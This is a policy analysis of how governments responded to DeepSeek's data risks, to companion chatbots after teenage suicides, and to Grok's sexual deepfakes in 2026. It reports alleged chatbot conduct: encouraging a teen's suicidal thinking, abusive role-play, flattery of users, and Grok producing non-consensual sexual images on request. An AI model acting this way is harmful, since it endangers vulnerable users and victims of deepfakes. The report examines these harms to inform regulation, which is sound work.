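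American government bodies restricted DeepSeek one by one. The Navy told its personnel on 24 January not to use it "in any capacity". The Pentagon blocked it on its main unclassified network four days later, after staff had used it for about two days. The House of Representatives and NASA restricted it by the end of the month. Texas, New York, Virginia and Oregon were among the states that followed in the next two weeks, and Kansas passed a statute in April. According to Christakis and Raj, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic also barred DeepSeek from government devices. Canada's technology chief cited privacy rather than espionage, so the two concerns sometimes overlapped within one measure.

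Most of these governments were reusing a policy they already had, the TikTok bans of early 2023, which Australia joined on 4 April that year. The same argument applies to DeepSeek, because a Chinese company collects data from phones and Chinese law may compel it to hand the data over. A device ban also doesn't require a court, proof of wrongdoing or the company's cooperation, and officials can use another chatbot instead.

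The reuse of earlier restrictions is clearest in the legal texts. Australia issued its TikTok and DeepSeek directions under the same framework, then used it against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, 17 days after the DeepSeek direction. Georgia added DeepSeek to an existing list of banned platforms. In Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would direct the White House budget office to write standards for removing the app from federal devices. The bill takes its title and method from the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. The DeepSeek bill had not passed by January 2026.

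### Whether governments copied one another

The clearest copying took place inside Australia. The federal direction did not bind the states, but five of them issued their own versions within the month, each referring to it. The South Australian Government based its version, which took effect the day after the federal direction, on the federal finding that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable risk. The Victorian Government described its *Administrative Guideline* as following the federal direction. The Tasmanian Government told staff about the federal ban before announcing its own, which used almost the same words to require agencies to "prevent access, use or installation" of DeepSeek products. Queensland also aligned its policy with the federal direction, but replaced it before the end of February with a general policy on restricted applications.

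The state texts were copycat regulation, at least in form. The mechanism looks like learning, because state governments have no intelligence services and relied on the federal assessment. These texts are weaker evidence about copying between countries, because countries do not share a security framework or a national press.

There is little evidence that countries copied one another's restrictions. A column in the Taipei Times claimed that other nations had "followed suit" after Taiwan and that this proved Taiwan right, but its only evidence was the order of events. Lim (2025), in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*, likewise placed South Korea after Australia and Taiwan. Such lists can also overstate how many countries imposed bans. The Korea Times counted Japan among the countries that had banned DeepSeek from government devices, whereas the Taipei Times column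 described a minister's reminder to avoid it and a warning about sensitive information.

Australia's government said its ban was in line with action in other countries and was based on advice from its own security agencies (Grattan, 2025, *Government bans DeepSeek from official devices*). Like the governments in Gilardi's Dalai Lama example, ministers may simply have found a foreign precedent useful to cite.

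Restrictions could plausibly have spread through allied intelligence links, since Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. None of the public documents shows that one ally asked another to act. Britain's response is also evidence against strong pressure from within the alliance. Its National Cyber Security Centre called using DeepSeek a "personal choice" for the public and warned that data typed into it would go to China, but the government announced no general ban on using it on official devices.

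By 7 February, eight days before the halt to downloads, South Korea's privacy commission was sharing information with its British, French and Irish counterparts and discussing a joint response. None of those three had suspended DeepSeek, so the halt was not copied from them. The commission also knew about Italy's order, and one of its officials contrasted it with DeepSeek's voluntary withdrawal in South Korea. The contact may have sped up the inquiry, but the halt is easier to explain by what the commission found in the app's traffic.

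Governments may have copied each other, but the main alternative explanation is that each acted independently because it was worried about the same Chinese laws. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Oregon's officials and the Czech cyber security agency both cited Chinese law, and Taiwan, which has the most to fear from Chinese espionage, was among the first to ban DeepSeek in the public sector. Governments also had the powers to impose such restrictions before January 2025.

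Governments restricted DeepSeek at about the same time because millions of people, including civil servants, had downloaded it. Fear of Chinese law does not explain the timing, because that law had not changed that month and also applied to other Chinese chatbots. Western Australia said its ban did not cover other AI products. That fear does explain why governments chose device bans, which they already had as a remedy. If governments influenced one another across borders, they probably did so mainly in 2022 and 2023, when they settled on device bans as the answer to TikTok.

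India's response covered AI tools more generally. On 29 January its finance ministry told staff to avoid them on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The ministry was worried about confidential documents leaving the government, whichever country they went to.

### What remained in force, and the open weights

Italy's order was still in force at the end of January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj. Australia's direction was still on the department's official list after 26 February 2026, when the department added another direction, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia*, a record of trade restrictions, gives no revocation date for it. Neither measure expires on a fixed date, so both probably still applied in late 2026. The public could download the app again in South Korea and had never lost access to it in Germany.

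These measures mainly restrict the service that DeepSeek runs, which sends users' questions to the company's servers to be answered. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Its licence lets anyone download them, run the model on their own computers and build products with it. People who run the model themselves can keep their questions on their own machines, out of reach of DeepSeek and the Chinese government.

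Running the weights elsewhere removes the privacy problem that prompted most of the restrictions, but not the others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found that DeepSeek's models had security vulnerabilities and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Banning the app doesn't fix either problem in products that others have built on the weights, and no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

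Officials disagreed about whether local copies of DeepSeek's models were safe. Taiwan's science minister advised researchers to download the model to computers that held no personal data, and India's technology minister said that hosting it on Indian servers would let developers use it safely. But Luxembourg's privacy regulator advised against installing the model files at all. The University of Idaho, applying requirements from the US Department of Energy, banned both DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights from devices the department owns. Victoria's definition covers products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which could include a version hosted by another company.

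The bans did not stop DeepSeek's models from spreading. Downloads of the models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, although one developer can download many files. Microsoft's researchers estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but only a small share in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute the low Western share partly to regulation. The estimates cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of competition, because Western users could choose among several American chatbots that are hard to obtain in Belarus or Russia.

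## Companion chatbot laws after teenage suicides

The laws on companion chatbots began with the deaths of particular teenagers and took much longer to pass than the DeepSeek bans. New York passed the first one about seven months after a mother sued over her son's suicide, and California passed its own a year after the suit. By mid-2026 about a dozen American states had such a law.

A companion chatbot is a program that keeps up a social relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or mentor. Companies sell Character.AI and Replika for this purpose, but people can also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% do so daily, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

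### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), she also sued Google because of its ties to the start-up, whose co-founders Google had hired. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship.

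Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected that defence in May 2025 and let the case go forward as a product liability claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Because the companies agreed to settle, no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

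Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

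The Raine case has not reached a verdict. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined it with other suits over ChatGPT, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers told the court in July the total could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

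In both cases the trigger was the lawsuit, which came months after the death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, before Setzer did. She had talked with Character.AI chatbots for months. Her family did not sue until September 2025, so the legislators who wrote the first bills could not have known about her. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and a legal complaint is often the first document to make them public. In Birkland's terms, policymakers and the public learn of the harm at the same time, when the complaint is filed.

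### From the courts to the legislatures

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed safeguards for AI companions in January 2025, and the legislature passed them with the state budget in May. In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced a companion chatbot bill, SB 243, that January. Garcia campaigned for it.

Raine's death could not have prompted either measure, but it helped the Californian one. The bill drew more attention after his death and after reports that internal Meta documents had depicted "romantic" chats between its chatbot and children, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conduct. He feared it would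 amount to banning minors from using companion chatbots entirely.

Federal officials acted faster but only demanded information. On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Such orders do not accuse anyone, and the FTC's announcement named neither family.

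Five days later Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. In October senators proposed the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions. In April 2026 Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, under which parents would control their children's use through "family accounts" (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Six months later Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

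State legislators had meanwhile heard directly from bereaved parents, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026). Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026, and Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills across the states that year. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states had laws by June but names only eleven, including New York and California, which had acted in 2025. Hawaii followed with its own law by July, while Arizona's governor vetoed a bill.

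The first two states then passed further laws. California's legislature named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine and passed it by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. When Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October, she shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The description matches the Raine case, although LaCasse does not name the family.

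Lawsuits can spread a response in ways that a regulator's order cannot. Parents can testify in any legislature that invites them. Lawyers can reuse the same legal theories, which Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. Public officials can use them too, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws.

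Families abroad can also sue in the company's home country. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Such a suit could lead to damages or changes to the product without Canada passing any rule.

Companies changed their products before most of the laws took effect. OpenAI published a post on improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued and announced parental controls a week later. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from its chatbots. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that some companies may have been trying to prevent federal regulation.

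### What the laws require and where the clauses came from

The duties grew across the five laws below. The entries for the second Californian law combine the committee's July analysis with the summary of the final text in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

| Law | Disclosure that it is AI | Suicide and self-harm | Age checks | Sexual content and minors | Who can sue |
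|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, May 2025 | Every three hours, all users | Referral to crisis services | None | No rule | Attorney general |
| California SB 243, October 2025 | When users could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Published protocol with referral to crisis services | None | No explicit images; no telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
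| Washington HB 2225, March 2026 | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Protocol also covers eating disorders | None | No explicit content | Injured users |
| California SB 1119, September 2026 | Notice to every child | Adds alerts to parents | Age bracket sent by the device | Adds romantic role-play | Public prosecutors and harmed families |
| New York, October 2026 | Chatbot may not pose as a person | Chatbot may not encourage self-harm | Several methods, one without government ID | No explicit material | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

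The three-hour interval between reminders is the clearest sign of copying. California, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Rhode Island all used it after New York did, though nothing about the harm suggests three hours rather than two or four. Washington and Connecticut kept it for adults and added an hourly reminder for minors.

State laws define companion chatbots in two ways. California's definition covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Washington's law repeats both phrases, according to a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Several other states define a companion partly by whether it asks personal or emotional questions unprompted, a test that New York had used in 2025.

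Legislators also borrowed from AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed. New York's second law builds on its language, and in July 2026 two groups asked California to take up parts of the New York text. The committee's staff suggested that Padilla consider aligning the bills. The final version of SB 1119 included a ban on romantic role-play that was not in the June version. Padilla's office traces the ban to AB 1064, though it may have come directly from that bill or by way of New York. SB 1119 also restored independent audits, which legislators had removed from SB 243 after industry objections.

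Some of the shared text probably came from industry. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six resembled Oregon's law but were weaker in similar ways. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could spare Google and Meta. The bills also limited families' ability to sue, in the strictest cases by leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone.

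Google supported three of the bills and did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in writing them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported in September that technology companies were still seeking exemptions for key products. By July, five of the six states had a chatbot law, though amendments may have changed the wording. Shared wording is weaker evidence that one state followed another when a company was lobbying in several states at once. Public Citizen's model bill had a similar effect on election deepfake laws, but the group wanted stricter rules.

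Advocates also circulate model bills. The Electronic Privacy Information Center offers legislators its *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which treats chatbots as products and holds their makers liable for harm. In early 2026, OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure, then shelved it after other child safety groups objected. SB 1119 builds on that proposal, and OpenAI supported the law.

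### Responses outside the United States

Within three weeks of Garcia's lawsuit, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, referred to Setzer's case in an open letter. The letter, dated 8 November 2024, mentioned an American teenager who had died after forming a relationship with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot. It also mentioned chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, so Ofcom had a domestic reason to write as well. The letter explained how the existing Online Safety Act applied to chatbots but created no new duties.

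American influence on Australia's rules was probably weaker than their timing suggests. On 9 September 2025, two weeks after the Raines sued, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered codes that require companies to keep AI companions from discussing sex, suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with children. But in July 2024, before either lawsuit, eSafety had told the industry to start drafting the codes. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, justified the rules on companions by citing Australian reports of children as young as ten spending hours a day with the chatbots.

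In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The rules would require providers to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when a user talks about suicide, and get a guardian's consent before a minor uses emotional companionship services. The draft does not mention any foreign case. Its requirements resemble the American ones, but China had already limited the time minors could spend on online games, so its regulators had a domestic model.

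In 2024, before Garcia sued, the European Union adopted its AI Act, which required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, in a non-binding vote that mainly concerned social media. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reported that Gill Whitehead, an Oxford policy fellow, predicted at a Dublin conference in 2026 that more incidents would bring more regulation, because society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children".

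Italy had acted long before any of these governments. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before its ChatGPT order, the Garante told the American company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. It argued that the app did not check ages and endangered children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. No other European authority issued a similar order.

Several things could explain why nobody followed Italy. Replika was a small app, the Garante could cite a risk but not a death, and data protection law is poorly suited to emotional harm. American legislators seem to have taken little from the case. The Californian committee's 26-page analysis describes violence linked to chatbots in Finland and Canada but does not mention Italy's order. The only European lesson it reports is from business groups, who said that audits under European law were expensive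 and never-ending.

### Whether the duties fit the harm

Every state on MultiState's list requires reminders that the chatbot is an AI, but the lawsuits give little reason to think that confusion about this caused the deaths. When Setzer used Character.AI, it displayed a notice that its characters' statements were made up. Fraser and colleagues, quoted by the California Assembly committee, report that users often know a companion is artificial and feel attached to it anyway.

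Crisis referrals address the danger more directly but may not be enough. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT gave many referrals of the kind the 2025 laws require. The complaint by Raine's parents concerns what else ChatGPT told him and OpenAI's failure to stop the conversations. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company used blocking technology for requests involving copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

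SB 243's sexual content rule also fits the Setzer case poorly. It covers images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, but the alleged abuse took place in written role-play.

The 2026 laws more directly address the alleged cause, a chatbot that agrees with and flatters a vulnerable person. The committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were right, and users trusted such chatbots more. SB 1119 restricts excessive praise and emotionally manipulative replies, and the July version limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. The study measured ordinary users' attitudes to personal conflicts, so it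 supports the general concern but does not show that these rules would prevent suicides.

No results are available yet, and companies need not report data under SB 243 until July 2027. TechNet, an industry group, argued that California should not add a second law before it could judge the first. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said at the Dublin conference that researchers had needed whistleblowers and internal studies to establish the harms of social media. He said the harms of chatbots may be harder to establish because each conversation is usually between one person and a machine.

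### Objections over privacy, speech and support

To protect children, a company must first identify which users are children, which raises privacy concerns. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that verifying a minor's age always invades privacy. Both 2026 laws try to limit the intrusion. In California, parents enter a child's age on the device, which then sends apps only an age bracket. New York requires companies to delete age data after the check. Neither law solves the problem entirely, since a child may use an adult's device and New York's checks also apply to adults.

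Opponents also object on free speech grounds. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, says the ban on excessive flattery is too vague to obey and invites censorship. The committee's staff reply that text a system produces on its own does not express any person's views, and cite the Florida ruling in the Setzer case. That ruling was preliminary, and the case settled before a higher court could review it.

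New York's law is easier to criticize as vague. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

Some users would lose help they value. Fraser and colleagues describe people who turn to companions during stress or bereavement because the chatbot is always available and does not judge them. TechNet adds that California's definition covers general assistants, so a time limit designed for companions could also cut off a 17-year-old who is using one for schoolwork. Supporters answer that the rules leave chatbots available and that parents can change the settings. This defence is weaker for alerts to parents, because a teenager who expects one may not confide in anyone.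 The July version of SB 1119 required companies to warn children with linked accounts that a parent might be told of a risk to their safety. The warning is fairer to children but could make them less likely to confide.

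## Blocks, investigations and bans after Grok's sexual deepfakes in 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted its sexual deepfakes publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns, whereas the conversations that led to the companion chatbot laws stayed private until families sued. Officials in Paris, New Delhi and London responded to the deepfakes within days. By the end of January 2026, three countries had blocked Grok, and authorities in eight other jurisdictions had opened inquiries or demanded changes.

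### What Grok did, and how often

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had been receiving reports of sexual images made with Grok since late 2025, according to Hendrix and Jahangir's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026). The abuse grew enormously in the last week of December, when X gave its users a one-click way to have Grok alter any picture on the platform, whoever had posted it. A user could also reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction to undress the person, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a law firm's analysis, calls the result a "deluge".

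Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

The figure that officials and journalists quote most comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023 over earlier research. The group estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children, as Jahangir reported in *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (2026). It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from 29 December, used an AI tool to pick out the sexualised ones, and scaled up the result, which implies that about 65% of the sample was sexualised.

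The estimate for children is much less precise, because it is based on about 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

Neither number is a count of sexual deepfakes, because the group classed people in swimwear or underwear as "sexualised" and did not look at what users had asked for. The three million therefore include images of invented people and of adults who had altered pictures of themselves. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the group judged them only by how they looked, and eSafety's early reviews of possible child cases in Australia found none that met the legal threshold. Still, if only one in ten of the three million showed a real person who had not consented, Grok made 300,000 sexual deepfakes in less than a fortnight.

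### January 2026, day by day

| Date | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Confirmed that they would investigate, after complaints from French lawmakers |
| 3 January | India's IT ministry | Sent X a notice demanding a report on the steps it had taken |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Told X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
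| 9 January | X | Limited Grok's image-making on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation into X |
| 13 January | Malaysia | Announced legal action against X and xAI |
| 14 January | X | Said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI |
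| 15 January | Philippines | Announced a block on Grok |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Widened an existing investigation of X to cover the deepfakes and xAI |
| 20 January | Brazil | Gave xAI 30 days to stop the images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal case against X |

Seven of the thirteen official actions came in the six days from 10 to 15 January. Countries may have been copying one another, but growing news coverage over the same days would explain the timing equally well.

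Several authorities moved quickly because they already had a case open. The Commission's order of 8 January extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and illegal content. When the Commission opened its formal case, it also extended an investigation dating from December 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Canada's commissioner was already investigating X, and eSafety had already sent the company formal demands for information about child sexual exploitation. These regulators were in contact with X before Christmas, so they did not need another country's example to turn their attention to it.

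The legal grounds also varied far more than they had after ChatGPT or Clearview AI. Ofcom (2026) asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before changing its service, prevented people from seeing such content and removed it quickly. The Commission asked similar questions under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and also asked whether X had submitted a risk assessment before bringing Grok into the network. Canada's commissioner asked whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal data. In Brazil, the consumer agency, the data protection authority and federal prosecutors acted together and told xAI to build systems that find and remove the images and suspend the accounts responsible.

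India relied on the duty of care that platforms must meet to keep their protection from liability for users' posts. X reported that it had blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts. Jahangir writes that officials found this inadequate because it did not address the policies that had let users make the images.

No American federal regulator had responded by 16 January, when Hendrix and Jahangir last updated their list. Senator Ted Cruz called the images a clear violation of the Take It Down Act, which he had sponsored, but the law did not require platforms to remove images until May. Three Democratic senators wrote to Apple and Google, asking them to enforce their app store rules.

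### How the three blocks ended

All three governments described their blocks as temporary and said what would end them.

| Country | Blocked | What the government asked for | Access restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Changes to content moderation and formal registration as an online service provider | 1 February, conditionally, after X set out its measures in writing |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Effective safeguards, above all for images of women and children | 23 January, after X added safety measures |
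| Philippines | 15 January | Stronger safeguards and compliance with national law | From 21 January, after the developer promised to remove the image-altering tools |

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Commission described its block as "a preventive and proportionate measure" while legal proceedings continued. Philippine authorities treated the undressing feature as a cybercrime, specifically a form of online sexual exploitation of children.

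The blocks were easy to get around. They covered Grok but not X, and The Guardian found that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still reach the chatbot after the announcements. Their main effect was probably to put pressure on the company. Within five days of Indonesia's decision, X had announced its restrictions and sent representatives to meet the ministry in Jakarta. Ofcom also opened an investigation during those days, with a possible fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, so the concession cannot be credited to the blocks alone.

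The governments lifted their blocks largely based on what the company told them. Indonesia kept the right to block Grok again if it found further violations.

### Why three Southeast Asian states blocked Grok and others investigated

Trajano (2026) offers the most developed explanation of the blocks in *Grok*, a commentary for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) adapted from the Lowy Institute piece. Trajano attributes them to the experience Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines already had of restricting websites over pornography, gambling or illegal sales. Malaysia, for example, had blocked more than 5,000 gambling sites since 2022. That experience gave officials legal powers and working routines they could apply to a chatbot in a weekend. Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation, since other religious societies saw the same images and did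 not block Grok. Trajano adds that the three governments cared about their international reputations.

The commentary's opening mistakenly refers to Britain's "banning of Grok". Britain investigated X but did not ban Grok, and a later passage of the commentary describes only investigations and a proposed ban.

The three blocking states fit Trajano's argument well, but other countries had also blocked platforms before and did not block Grok. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, but responded to Grok in January 2026 by sending X a notice. Brazil blocked X for more than a month in 2024. On 12 January 2026 a consumer group, the Brazilian Institute for Consumer Protection, asked the government to suspend Grok, and a member of congress also called for a suspension, but the authorities set a 30-day deadline instead. A Supreme Court judge had ordered the 2024 block, whereas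 three agencies handled the Grok case. Past experience of blocking may have been necessary for a fast block, but it was not enough.

Who held the power to block probably mattered as much as experience. In the three Southeast Asian states, a ministry or a telecommunications regulator could act directly. Ofcom has to persuade a court, and can seek an order only in the most serious cases of continuing violation, so on 11 January British officials had no legal means of copying Indonesia. Ofcom (2026) warned on 3 February that the law sets "a high bar" for such orders, partly because of their effect on free expression.

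Italy's Garante, which had suspended Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, could have acted alone against X only in an emergency. X has its European base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority. The Commission opened its own inquiry into Grok's images on 17 February, while Ireland's media regulator worked through the European Commission.

Malaysia blocked Grok one day after Indonesia did, but it was already heading for some kind of enforcement. Its regulator had sent X notices about Grok, and the reasons it published concern its own dealings with the company, which had mostly offered to act on content after users reported it. Indonesia's example could have affected when Malaysia acted or its choice of a block over a fine, but only that part of the response would be copycat regulation.

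The Philippines is a better candidate for having followed its neighbours. It announced its block five days after Indonesia's and a day after X promised to stop Grok undressing real people, which weakened the original reason for a block. By then two neighbours had also shown that a government could block Grok and still get X to negotiate. It is equally plausible that Philippine officials needed the five days to prepare the order and did not trust X's promise, which did not cover the separate Grok app.

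No country outside the region followed Indonesia's example. On 11 January Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the country was not considering a ban on X. Such a ban would have gone further than Indonesia's measure, which blocked the Grok chatbot but not the social network.

### The investigations by December 2026

In January, Ofcom called its case a matter "of the highest priority" and sent X legally binding demands for information within a week. In February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has not yet reached a provisional decision in the case.

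On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside the duties that specifically protect children without making a finding on them. According to the update on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X had by then fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography that should have been behind an age check. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

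British law also limits what Ofcom can investigate. The Online Safety Act covers material that users share or find through a search service, and pornography that a site publishes. A picture that Grok's own app makes for a single user is usually neither shared nor searched for. If it is pornographic, the company must keep children from accessing it, but the Act does not let Ofcom investigate how the app came to make an illegal image. Ofcom is therefore investigating X, where the images spread, but not xAI, whose model made them. To fill part of this gap, the Information Commissioner's Office opened a data protection case against both companies on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards.

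The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, according to Vergnolle, a legal scholar who has studied X's compliance. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X has published three such reports, and none assesses Grok. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on the platform as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If she is right, the Commission could find a violation without determining how many images Grok made. She also notes that the American government is pressing for weaker enforcement of the DSA as the case proceeds.

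French prosecutors, who work under criminal law, have gone further. They searched X's Paris offices in February, and Le Monde reported in March that they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise the company's value.

Private lawsuits in the United States accuse xAI of leaving out standard safeguards and of training Grok on child abuse images. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, estimated in its stock market listing documents that legal risks connected with Grok could cost it more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That is many times the £18 million minimum for Ofcom's cap on fines, and far more than any sum the authorities have yet demanded over the images.

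### Whether Grok still makes such images

Reuters tested X's promise in the second half of January. Nine of its reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to sexualise the images. They often stated that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and with 29 of 43 later in the month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests.

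The test was small, and reporters trying to make a system fail may succeed more often than ordinary users. It is still strong evidence that the safeguards were weak, because the reporters needed no technical tricks and rival companies had evidently solved the problem. It also suggests that Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the fault was fixed, although none of the reporters worked from either country. Articles were still repeating the result months later. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited the test in October without giving its date, but the test does not show how Grok behaved that autumn.

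In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok.com, Clubic reported. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. The pictures may have dated from before X's restrictions. If so, the failure was in deleting old images rather than blocking new ones. Either way, they were on xAI's own website, which the British investigation into X does not cover.

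### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU agreed to ban nudification tools within months, partly because it already had a suitable bill. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. The proposal did not include the ban, but governments and the European Parliament added it in 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May. The ban began to apply on 2 December. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament who steered the bill through the chamber, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. In talks among governments, the ban became known as the "Grok amendment", The Brussels Times reports in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

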